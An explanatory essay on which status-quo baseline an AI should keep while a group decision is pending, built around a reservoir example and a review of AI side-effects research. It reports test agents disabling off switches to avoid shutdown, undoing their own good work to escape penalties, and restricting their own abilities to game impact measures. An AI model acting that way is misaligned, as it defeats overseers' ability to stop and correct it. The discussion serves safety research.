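# Which status quo should an AI keep to while a collective decision is pending?

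## What does it mean for an AI to keep to a baseline while others decide?

Some decisions belong to a group, such as an assembly, an electorate or a company's board. Groups take time to decide, and an AI that already runs whatever the decision concerns has to behave in some way until they finish. It is usually told to keep the status quo. AI safety researchers use a more exact word, "baseline". A baseline is the state, course of events or action that people compare an AI's conduct against, or that the AI keeps to while it waits. This wait, called the pending period, begins when someone reserves a question for a collective decision or submits it for one, and ends when the decision takes effect.

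An instruction to keep the status quo causes little trouble for an AI with a single errand. If an assistant has drafted an email and its user wants to think it over, the draft can wait. An AI with continuing duties cannot simply stop, because people need water this week whatever the assembly does next month. Things also happen during the wait that nobody had in mind when they said "keep the status quo". *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post that takes up an argument by Lewis Anslow, argues that society keeps changing even when technology policy holds technology still. Where campaigners delayed nuclear power, pressure for economic growth continued, and the result was more coal rather than less use of power. Applying this to a waiting AI is a modest inference: its surroundings keep changing even if it freezes its own conduct.

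### A reservoir and an assembly

Suppose an AI takes over the gates of a reservoir that holds 100 units of water. Ten units flow in each week and ten flow out, half to district A and half to district B, so the level stays where it is. Then this happens:

| Week | Event | Weekly release to A and B | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI takes over | 5 and 5 | 100 |
| 4 | The AI shifts one unit from B to A; nobody objects | 6 and 4 | 100 |
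| 8 | The AI shifts another unit from B to A | 7 and 3 | 100 |
| 9 | B objects; an assembly will decide at week 20 | 7 and 3 | 100 |
| 10 | A drought cuts the inflow from 10 to 6 | 7 and 3 | 100 |
| 17.5 | The water intake fails, if total releases have stayed at 10 | 10 in total | 70 |
| 20 | The assembly decides | 10 in total | 60 |

In the last rows, 6 units come in and 10 go out each week, so storage falls by 4 a week. Starting from 100, it drops below 70 after seven and a half weeks, and the intake fails two and a half weeks before the assembly. B's complaint is about how the water is split, but the drought has raised a separate question of how much to release in total, and nobody has reserved that decision for anyone.

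Suppose that at week 12 the assembly's clerk tells the AI to keep the status quo until the assembly has voted. This instruction could mean at least four things.

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when someone switched the AI on.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now had the AI done nothing since that moment.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would follow if the AI did nothing in place of its latest action only.
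- The *last uncontested state* is the arrangement in force just before the dispute that the group now has to decide.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, defines the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. The "last uncontested state" baseline comes from the law, where courts use it in orders they make before judgment.

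At week 12, the starting-state baseline is a full reservoir of 100 units with the gates at 5 and 5. The inaction baseline also has the gates at 5 and 5, but the reservoir holds only 92 units, because the drought would have come with or without the AI and total releases would have been the same. The last uncontested state is the 6 and 4 split that B tolerated from week 4 to week 8. If the AI measures from its latest step, and doing nothing means leaving the gates alone, the status quo is the 7 and 3 split that B disputes.

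So the clerk's message, which looked like an instruction to favour nobody, could send B anything from 3 to 5 units a week. The drought made matters worse. Until week 10 the starting-state and inaction baselines coincided, since nothing had changed except what the AI itself had changed. From week 10 they drift apart by 4 units of storage a week. A clerk who had only ever seen the reservoir in ordinary weather would have had no reason to distinguish them. (Nor is the list complete. Someone could reasonably hold that the status quo is an established practice, which may itself call for regular changes.)

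### A yardstick and a fallback

This question is hard partly because people use baselines for two purposes. One is to measure how much an AI has changed, or how much good or harm it has done. The other is to give the AI a course of conduct to fall back on when it lacks the authority to do anything else. A baseline that suits one purpose may suit the other poorly.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a baseline only to measure an AI agent's performance. The baseline is the value, as judged by the agent's designers, of what happens if the world continues from its present state and nobody deploys the agent. Anything below that value counts as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below it without causing a catastrophe, so they add a much lower reference value, that of a course of events unrelated to what humans want. The severity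 of a failure depends on where it lies between the two values. The scheme doesn't require the agent to reproduce what would happen without it, and deploying an agent that did so would be pointless. The baseline also allows for change, since people in the world without the agent go on working and may well go on improving things.

People whose actions are judged against a baseline should not be free to redefine it afterwards. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices the risky actions of AI agents by comparing each one with a no-op action, which represents doing nothing. It defines an action as having side effects if, compared with the no-op, the action changes the likely state of certain listed things (ledgers, databases, legal commitments, production systems) and the agent cannot freely and immediately undo the change. The contract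 fixes the no-op in advance because otherwise an operator could see the bill and then choose the version of "doing nothing" that made it smallest. District A would be similarly tempted if someone asked it at week 12 what the status quo was.

AI companies' published rules for their own models contain baselines of the other sort. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a top tier of principles that no user or developer can override, and when two of these conflict, the model should "default to inaction". For longer tasks, it requires an agreed scope, which sets, among other things, when the AI must pause for approval. It also requires a shutdown timer, after which the AI stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a few things Claude must never do, and notes that "the null action of refusal" is always compatible with the list, because the list only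 restricts Claude's own actions and doesn't require it to bring about any outcome. It also says that refusal can still have serious downsides, and tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

These fallbacks suit an assistant that responds to requests, but they suit the reservoir much less well. This is an inference from what they require, since neither company was writing about reservoirs. Doing nothing satisfies every prohibition, but whether it satisfies a duty to supply water depends on where the gates stand and how much rain has fallen. From week 17.5, it does not. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of attempts to build AI that changes little beyond its task, relay an example in which the harm comes sooner. A self-driving car that does nothing as it approaches a bend will crash. Asking what would have happened if the car had done nothing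 is still a good way to measure the effects of its actions, but using inaction as the fallback would kill the passengers.

### How a penalty for change works

A baseline affects what an AI does once the AI is scored against it. This scoring is usually done with methods from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A *state* is everything relevant about the world at one moment. For the reservoir, it includes the amount of water stored, the inflow and the position of the gates. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, which here means setting the gates for a week. The state and action together determine the next state, or at least how likely each possible next state is. If the reservoir holds 100 units, and 6 flow in and 10 flow out, it starts the next week with 96. At each step the agent also receives a *reward*, a number that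 measures how well it is doing its task. Krakovna and colleagues include a no-op action, which they define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

They then subtract a penalty for change from the reward. At each time step *t* the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The action leads to a new state, sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The deviation measure, d, gives the distance between the two. The agent gets its task reward minus β times this distance, where β is a weight that the designer picks.

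Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain why a designer would penalize irreversible changes, by subtracting from the agent's reward, rather than forbid them. An agent crossing a room can go around a vase in its path and lose only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to save the vase. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which a flat ban would rule out however large the reward. With a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

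The same formula gives very different results for the reservoir depending on the baseline. Suppose the distance is the number of units a week that go to a different district than they would in the baseline, ignoring storage. With the gates at 7 and 3, the distance is 2 from a baseline of 5 and 5, 1 from a baseline of 6 and 4, and 0 from a baseline of 7 and 3. Suppose also that the AI's task, such as raising the total harvest, earns it 3 points a week more at 7 and 3 than at 5 and 5. If the baseline is 5 and 5, a weight of 1 makes the penalty 2 points, so the AI still scores better by leaving the gates at 7 and 3. A weight of 2 makes the penalty 4 points, so the AI scores better by going back to 5 and 5. If the baseline is 7 and 3, no weight would favour going back, because the penalty would then apply to the return.

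That is a toy calculation, and a different distance formula would change the numbers. The designer chooses the formula separately from the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues trace different kinds of bad behaviour to each choice. But a designer who chooses the weight and formula carefully and takes the baseline for granted has already decided much of what B is complaining about.

If an agent's task reward drops to zero, only the penalty for departing from the baseline remains, so the agent does best by staying as near the baseline as possible. The baseline then guides what the agent does as well as measuring its effects. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said that under a good penalty, an agent with no task reward should do best by following the baseline policy, which in the simplest case means doing nothing. This condition is meant to exclude penalties that would keep an agent busy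 holding the world close to some baseline state. Krakovna also conceded that outside toy environments "doing nothing is not so well defined".

While the decision is pending, the split between A and B seems to be roughly a case of zero task reward. The assembly has taken that question away from the AI, so the AI has no task there and should follow the baseline. This can't be true of the reservoir as a whole, because the AI still has the job of running the gates.

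### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on which baseline to choose comes mainly from research on AI side effects, meaning changes an agent makes that its task did not require. This research has produced the formal definitions and a number of experiments, typically in small simulated worlds where an agent has a task to finish and no collective decision is pending. The law has a much longer record. Courts make orders that govern a dispute until judgment, and labour law limits what an employer may change while bargaining with a union. But judges and labour boards deal with parties who have a stake in the outcome, and an AI waiting for others to decide ideally has none. Applying either field to such an AI therefore requires inference, and some of the inferences are weaker than others.

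Few writers have discussed what an AI should do while it waits for a collective decision, even in the past two years, when much has been published on other questions about AI agents. Work on collective control of AI is mostly about how to turn many people's views into a decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points at which a public could steer an AI system, from whether to authorise a use at all, through the choice of data and training objectives, to the system's behaviour once it is running. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) bases society's consent to an option on sufficient support, protection of minorities and the absence of a decisively better option. An assembly could use this work to make its decision at week 20, but it is less help to an AI waiting for that decision in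 weeks 9 to 19.

Engineers who build AI agents come closer, since their agents often have to wait for a person's approval. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends a pause before any binding commitment or high-impact change that nobody has explicitly authorised. The agent prepares everything, states exactly what it is about to do, and asks for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how to implement such a wait. The system saves a snapshot of the proposed action's whole context and sends a request to the approver, while the agent works on other tasks. Once the approver agrees, the action resumes exactly where it stopped, with the same parameters.

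That is sensible for a purchase order. For the reservoir, it would mean that a gate setting of 7 and 3, saved at week 9 with 100 units in store and 10 coming in, returns unaltered at week 20 with 60 in store and 6 coming in. The snapshot preserves the request but does not account for changes in the world during the pause. This kind of pause is also meant for actions that have not yet happened, whereas the gates have been at 7 and 3 since week 8.

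## What happens if the AI measures from the day it was switched on?

B objects to the way the gates already stand, so the AI could measure from a day before anyone had a complaint. The day the AI was switched on seems like a good candidate, because it has a definite date and comes before everything the AI did. Both the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline start from that day.

### Holding the world to its first day

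In the penalty formula, the starting-state baseline sets s′ₜ = s₀ for every t, where s₀ is the state on the first day. The AI loses points for any distance between the present state and s₀, whether it is week 12 or week 500.

This works as long as only the AI changes anything. Once something else does, the distance and the penalty grow even if the AI does nothing, because the formula has no term for what caused the change. An AI that can prevent or undo the change will score better by doing so, a behavior researchers call *interference*.

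During the drought, the AI can control the reservoir's releases but not its inflow. To hold storage at 100 units, it must release only the 6 units that flow in each week, which cuts total releases by 40%. If it starts in week 12, with 92 units left, it must release only 5 units a week, half the usual amount, to get back to 100 by the assembly's vote.

A cut might be a good idea, since it would keep the intake working past week 17.5. But the penalty favours it only because it would hold the water level steady. If the inflow rose to 14, the same penalty would favour releasing 14, whatever that did to the fields downstream. The cut also has to be divided between A and B. With 6 units to share, keeping the present proportions gives A 4.2 and B 1.8. Taking 2 units from each gives A 5 and B 1, and taking all 4 from A gives them 3 each. So an AI trying only to protect the water level would also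 have to decide the split, which the assembly reserved for itself.

The AI also can no longer fully match the conditions of the first day. With 6 units coming in, no gate setting keeps both releases at 5 units and the reservoir full.

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in gridworlds, simulated boards of squares that an agent moves around. The experiments, from 2018 and 2019, used agents that were tiny by today's standards, but they isolate the mechanism well. Each agent used tabular Q-learning, which means it kept a table estimating the long-run reward for every action in every state and corrected the table by trial and error. It trained for 10,000 episodes, making fewer and fewer random moves over the first 9,000 and none after that. The researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 for each design and kept the best one, so poor tuning alone does not explain a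 bad result. They averaged results over 20 random seeds and scaled performance so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the bad behaviour the environment was built to expose.

They combined each baseline with three measures of deviation. *Unreachability* is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state, compared with the baseline. *Attainable utility* is the change in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

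In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents under the relative-reachability and attainable-utility penalties, which are meant to make them careful, scored 0. They always removed the dish, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. With the inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

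Even with the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty did not cause interference, but only because it had no influence on the agent's choice of route. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 throughout.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a cruder version of the same fault. A toy train ran round a track in a room and would break if the agent stepped on it. One agent lost points for any departure from the features of the first state, including the train's position. It immediately broke the train to keep it in place.

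### Comparing with a world in which the AI did nothing

The inaction baseline gets rid of interference by letting the baseline state change over time. The baseline state s′ₜ is the state the world would have reached by time t if the AI had taken the no-op action at every step since s₀. The drought lowers the reservoir in both the baseline and the actual world, so it creates no difference between them.

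Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had proposed a more thorough version, in which the AI is compared with a world where nobody ever succeeded in turning it on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI forecasts the world in which the signal is blocked, and it loses points to the extent that the world in which the signal arrives looks different. The designers can make the chance of blocking as small as they like, because a forecast that assumes the signal was blocked does not depend on how likely that was. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the AI failed to start, its owners would probably try again, so the forecast has to leave out the most likely thing that people would do.

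A world where the AI was never turned on can be quite different from one where it was turned on but stayed idle. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings. They also warn that inaction from the first day can be dangerous when the agent takes over something already in motion, such as a car that a human was driving. In the reservoir example, an idle AI leaves the gates at 5 and 5 throughout the drought, and the intake fails in week 17.5. If nobody had installed the AI, the waterworks would presumably have kept its previous operator, who might well have cut releases in week 10. An instruction to match "the world without the AI" could therefore mean a world where the intake fails or one where it keeps working.

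It is also hard to know what that world would be like. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to count that as a large impact, because any small thing could have swung such an election, so they count only differences that someone could predict in advance. That seems right, but it makes the baseline a range of forecasts rather than a recorded history. The range for a reservoir is narrow after twenty weeks, but if an AI has run a city's water for ten years, nobody could say with much confidence what the farmers would otherwise have planted.

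### Undoing good work

The inaction baseline has its own fault, *offsetting*, in which the agent reverses the effects of its earlier actions to return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues built the Vase environment to test for this. A vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an agent that rescues the vase gets the reward once but is then penalized at every later step because the vase is still whole. It can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

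With the inaction baseline, agents under the discounted versions of the unreachability and relative-reachability penalties did exactly this, and scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. All the penalties did well with the starting-state baseline, since the vase was whole on the first day too. (They also did well with the stepwise inaction baseline, which charges for each change only once.)

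Some variants avoided offsetting with the inaction baseline. A discounted measure counts a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, so it penalizes even changes that the agent can easily reverse. An undiscounted measure counts only whether the agent could ever get there. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so undiscounted unreachability did not penalize it, and the agent had nothing to offset. The same was true of undiscounted relative reachability when it counted only losses of reachability. When it also counted gains, it penalized the rescue, and the agent offset it. One attainable-utility variant avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers attributed to training that had probably not converged.

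The variants that reliably avoided the problem did not penalize reversible changes. That helps little at the reservoir, because B still has a complaint even though the AI can reverse any gate setting within a week.

Offsetting could do real damage there. Suppose a manager gives the AI a one-off reward for saving the intake, and the AI earns it by cutting releases in week 15. From week 17.5 onwards, the intake still works, but in the baseline it is broken. The AI incurs a penalty for this difference every week, and it can end the penalty by opening the gates until the intake fails.

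One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it would lose more by breaking the vase than it would gain. Krakovna and others proposed this in 2020, and Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of a finished task. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down.

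In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled the switch. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty tested, probably because disabling it was irreversible. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the relative-reachability and attainable-utility penalties that counted only losses. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then reach nothing, so staying on involves no loss by comparison. The result favours measuring from the fixed first day, because an assembly that has reserved a decision will want to be able to stop the AI in the meantime, and a baseline in which the AI has already been stopped gives that ability no weight.

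On balance, researchers have turned against both the starting-state and inaction baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which trains agents to avoid side effects and help others, uses neither. It faults the starting-state baseline for penalizing the agent for changes it did not cause, and the inaction baseline for letting penalties accumulate from a single behaviour.

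### Scoring better by giving up abilities

If a penalty depends on what the agent *could* do, the agent may try to evade it in another way. Stuart Armstrong described this in a July 2020 forum post, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. Armstrong calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later.

In the post's example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button eight steps away. It is penalized according to how easily it could get to a red button, which it has no reason to press. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, and the direct route to the blue one passes within three squares of it, which raises the penalty. A detour keeps the robot well away from the red button but takes 46 steps. Both baselines that begin on the first day compare the robot with one that never leaves its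 starting square. The real robot can therefore avoid the penalty if it can block itself for a while from moving south, which it was never going to do anyway. As long as the block keeps it at least seven turns from the red button, it can take the direct route without being penalized for the extra access.

Some commenters thought this pointed to a central problem for such penalties. One added that the restriction may sometimes be welcome, because the agent then gains a narrow ability instead of general power. Others doubted the framing, because the inconsistency appears only if the model of the environment leaves out the act of blocking. If the model includes it, so that "cannot go south at present" is part of the state, the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser and is consistent. Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, accepts this but says it offers little reassurance,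 since both descriptions fit the same robot. The second just describes the robot as moving into a state where some choices are unavailable, instead of restricting its future choices.

The reply seems correct as a matter of definition, but it doesn't resolve the practical worry. If the reservoir AI's score depended on what it could do with the gates, jamming one might be an easy way to improve the score, and the assembly would be left with a jammed gate. A rule that fixes the no-op in advance, like the one in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, would not prevent this, because the AI would be changing its own abilities rather than the baseline. A penalty based only on facts such as the water level or the deliveries to each district would avoid the problem.

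### What the first day says about people's wishes

The best reason to measure from the first day anyway is that people had usually been arranging the world for some time before the AI arrived. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains the idea with an elaborate house of cards. Someone who comes across one for the first time knows not to knock it down. They can't know this from experience or evolution, but they can tell that someone must have built it and wouldn't have gone to such trouble without caring about the result.

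Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the environment for T steps before the robot arrived, and that she usually, though not always, chose the actions that served her goals best. Let θ stand for the weights that Alice puts on different features of the world, such as broken vases or apples in a basket. For each candidate θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which Alice could have produced the state that the robot now sees. It then picks the θ that makes that state most likely:

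θ* = argmax ln p(s₀ | θ)

If Alice crossed a room with a vase in the middle and the vase is still whole, she probably cares about not breaking vases. Walking on the carpet doesn't change how it looks, so we can infer little from it about what she cares about.

The algorithm now uses the first day as evidence of what people want, rather than as a target. In the toy train room, it gave no weight to the train's position, because assuming that someone cared about it would not help explain the scene. The robot walked around both the train and the vase. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the method to interfere in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. It did not interfere here, but this was one small room, and the researchers gave the robot the right features and a perfect model of how the room worked.

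The algorithm could also infer that people wanted something kept going. In another test, the train stopped if it ran for ten steps without a fresh battery, and the robot's task reward covered only a door. Agents penalized for change, measured against either the first day or inaction, let the train stop because fetching a battery counted as a side effect. The new algorithm inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run, so the robot delivered the other battery.

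The method's limits are just as relevant to a collective decision. When a vase stood far from any path that Alice would sensibly take, the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from finding it whole, and broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered more paths and spared the vase. Shah and colleagues also note that people want oxygen in the air although no one put it there, so the method would miss that wish. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the approach to simulated bodies that learn to move, and recovered fairly good behaviour from a small number of observed states, but it concludes that the state of the world cannot fully replace direct instruction about goals.

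The reservoir's gate settings at week 0 are some evidence that people wanted an equal split, and stronger evidence the longer the split had lasted. But they don't show whether people wanted a full reservoir or steady deliveries. While 10 units came in and 10 went out, both wishes were consistent with the same settings, and they first call for different settings in the drought. The battery test had the same weakness. The algorithm could barely distinguish a wish to keep the train running from a dislike of batteries, but it worked because both led to the same action.

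The algorithm also assumes a single Alice, but the reservoir has two districts that disagree. An equal split might reflect an agreement between them, or which of them had more influence when someone built the gates. Shah and colleagues leave to future work the case where several people shaped the environment for different ends. They also suggest that where the inferred wishes conflict with the robot's instructions, the robot might do better to report the conflict and ask. That seems to be the right way for a waiting AI to use the first day. It can tell the assembly what the arrangement was and how long it had lasted, and let the assembly judge what that proves.

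### The no-agent world as a line between benefit and harm

Side-effects research compares *states* and penalizes any distance between them, whereas Marklund and colleagues compare *values*. A penalty on distance can lead to offsetting, where an agent rescues a vase and then puts it back because the rescue counts as a deviation from the baseline. If the agent compares values instead, the rescue counts as an improvement, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

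Marklund and colleagues write V∅ for their no-agent value and V⊥ for their much lower value of events unrelated to human wishes. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, which runs from 0 at V∅ to 1 at V⊥, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In the paper's worked example, people on a grid 48 squares wide have been moving the world towards a square they like, and they will keep doing so if nobody deploys an agent. V⊥ is 0 and V∅ is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from how good things already are on the day of deployment, and about 3.7 from the improvements people would go on to make. An agent that froze the grid at its first state would therefore score 4.1, which is 47% of the way from V∅ down to V⊥, the bottom of the scale. This is a strong argument against the starting-state baseline for any wait long enough for people to get something done, but it depends on people making things better. According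 to the paper, the no-agent value could be negative in contrived cases where human activity made things worse.

The reservoir raises a difficulty that the grid does not, because the grid involves only one set of preferences. The AI's gates at 7 and 3 are above the line if total harvest is the measure, but they may be below it if B's harvest counts for more. To draw the line, someone has to decide how much a unit of water is worth in each district, which is roughly what the assembly has to settle by week 20.

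### Does the AI owe district B any water?

Suppose the AI accepts the inaction baseline and tries to return to it in week 9, when B objects. How it can do this depends on what it includes in the state. If it includes only the gates and the water level, it can return the gates to 5 and 5 and be exactly on the baseline, because total releases have been 10 a week all along.

If the state includes what each district has received, going back to 5 and 5 is not enough. B lost one unit a week from week 4 to week 8 and two units the week after, for a total of 6. To bring both districts' totals to what they would have been without the AI, the AI must give B more than 5 units a week for a while, for instance by setting the gates at 3 and 7 for three weeks. If the 7 and 3 split stays until the vote, B loses another 22 units and the shortfall reaches 28. Making that up at two extra units a week would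 take fourteen weeks. In the drought, 28 units is more than the reservoir takes in over a month.

Lindner and colleagues offer a test for when offsetting is desirable. An AI may undo something that was only a means to its task, such as a door that a robot opened on its way to the shops, but not what the task was for, such as the vase being whole. At the reservoir, A's bigger harvest was the purpose and B's shortage was the means, so the test seems to favour making up the shortage. But the test works when the means and the end are separate, and here they depend on the same water. The robot can close the door and still do its shopping, whereas every unit of water returned to B comes out of A's fields.

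The time elapsed is a better guide to whether the debt should be repaid. Naiff and Goel accept some offsetting in the short term but warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on them. In week 9, A has had only one week at 7 units, and the debt of 6 is small enough to clear before most people have adjusted to the change. By week 20, A's farmers may have planted for 7 units a week, and B's may have lost a crop in week 14 that extra water in week 25 can't save. Repayment would then disrupt A again and do little to make up for B's loss.

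Even the early repayment assumes that 5 and 5 was the right split. If the assembly decides in week 20 that A should have had 7 all along, the AI will have taken 6 units from A by mistake, and A can ask for them back. The AI can avoid that risk by recording B's shortfall each week and leaving repayment to the assembly, which could order it in water or money, or decide that B is owed nothing. But the AI still has to choose where to set the gates in the meantime. At 7 and 3 the recorded shortfall grows by two units a week, and at 5 and 5 it stops growing because B has got part of what it asked for.

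## Does comparing each step with doing nothing solve the problem?

B's shortfall appears only when B is compared with an imagined world that diverged from the real one in week 0. The AI could drop that comparison and check each week only what its latest action changed. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this method, called the stepwise inaction baseline, to prevent offsetting.

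To find this baseline, take the state just before the agent's latest action and replace that one action with the no-op. Everything the agent did earlier stands. In the notation of the penalty formula,

s′ₜ₊₁ = the state that follows sₜ if the agent takes the no-op action

The inaction baseline is the course of events that would have followed if the AI had done nothing from s₀ onward, while the stepwise baseline starts again from the actual state at every step.

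Suppose doing nothing means leaving the gates alone. In week 8 the AI moves them from 6 and 4 to 7 and 3. The baseline for that week is 6 and 4, so the distance is 1. In week 9 the baseline is 7 and 3, and the AI leaves the gates there, so the distance is 0.

### Why the agent stops interfering and offsetting

An agent that does nothing receives no penalty, because its actual state and its baseline state are the same. This holds however much the world changes around it, so it gains nothing by taking the sushi off the belt or by holding the reservoir at 100 units. An agent that rescues the vase is penalized at most once, at the step when it collects its reward. By the next step the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so putting it back would not cancel the penalty and might add another.

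The experiments support this. With the stepwise baseline, Krakovna and colleagues got near-optimal behaviour in the Sushi test under every penalty they tried, as well as good results in the Vase test. But a good baseline cannot make up for a poor deviation measure, as another of their tests showed. The agent had to push a box either into a corner, where it would stay for good, or to the side, where the agent could still shift it. The unreachability penalty failed with all three baselines. Moving the box at all made the baseline state unreachable, so both routes received the maximum penalty and the agent took the shorter one.

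Turner and colleagues also explain the assumptions behind each baseline about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well, while one who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will do so. With the stepwise baseline, the designer allows for people who keep rearranging things in response to the agent's actions.

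That last assumption suits a long-running AI. If A's farmers replant for 7 units a week and B's farmers dig wells, the stepwise baseline includes both adjustments, whereas an AI returning to the inaction baseline would disrupt them. The stepwise baseline is also much easier to work out, because it requires only the present state and a forecast of one step, rather than a reconstruction of ten years of farming without the AI.

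### Harm that takes longer than one step

A one-step forecast can miss delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a vase dropped from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is in the air and still whole, so little seems to have changed. When it hits the ground some steps later, it would have done so even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

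The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what happens from a given state if the agent does nothing more. The designer runs one from the actual state after the action and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in their earlier paper that this misses anything that happens after that time, and they used a weighted average over all later steps instead:

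RV(s) = (1 − γ) · (V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Here s₀ is the state where the forecast starts, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on. V measures something the agent could achieve from each state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The penalty depends on the difference in RV between the two forecasts.

Suppose the AI raises total releases from 10 units to 11 in week 10, as the drought begins. After a week the reservoir holds 95 units instead of 96, which looks trivial, but in the rollouts the intake fails in week 16 instead of week 17.5.

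Turner and colleagues give an off-switch example in which the gap is far larger. The agent will be shut off permanently unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the penalty tracks only how long the agent could stay on. With the discount from their experiments, 0.996 a step, staying on forever has a value of 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which has a value of 249. A one-step comparison therefore penalizes escaping shutdown by only 1. In a rollout, the agent keeps doing nothing and the switch turns it off, so the penalty reflects most of the 250.

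They tested this by changing one design choice at a time. The designs in the table below all avoided two kinds of direct damage, pushing a crate into a corner and bumping into a person, but differed on the other tests.

| Design | Leaves the off switch alone | Avoids offsetting | Avoids interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |
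| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, penalizing only losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |

The result for the starting-state baseline conflicts with that of Krakovna and colleagues, whose agents left the switch alone. The difference is probably due to the penalty weight. Turner's agent also left the switch alone once the weight exceeded 1, and Krakovna and colleagues tried several weights up to 300 and chose the best.

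An assembly that wants to be able to stop its AI therefore needs to combine the stepwise baseline with rollouts and a penalty on gains as well as losses in the agent's abilities, because staying on counts as a gain over being off. But at the reservoir, a penalty on gains also penalizes the AI for preventing damage. If it cuts releases in week 15 to save the intake, the intake works in the rollout with the cut and fails in the one without it, and the penalty applies to that improvement.

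Lindner and colleagues note that rollouts also have a flaw, because they allow the agent only one action and then assume it does nothing. An agent that jumps in the forecast therefore cannot prepare to land. Likewise, if the reservoir AI opened the gates for an hour to flush out silt, the rollout would leave them open until the reservoir was empty. Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead. That would be more realistic, but the penalty would then depend on what the agent planned to do next, which is harder for an outsider to check.

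### An open door and a red light

Even with rollouts, a problem remains, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020 with a robot that has to go to the shops. The robot must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the robot opens the door, the rollout includes the broken vase, so the robot receives a penalty for it. The penalty is the same whether or not the robot later closes the door.

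Once the robot is outside, the open door is part of the present state. If the robot does nothing from there, the vase breaks, so the baseline includes the broken vase. Leaving the door open adds no penalty, and closing it takes time, so the robot leaves it open and goes to the shops. The inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to close the door, because in that baseline the robot stays at home, the door stays closed and the vase stays whole.

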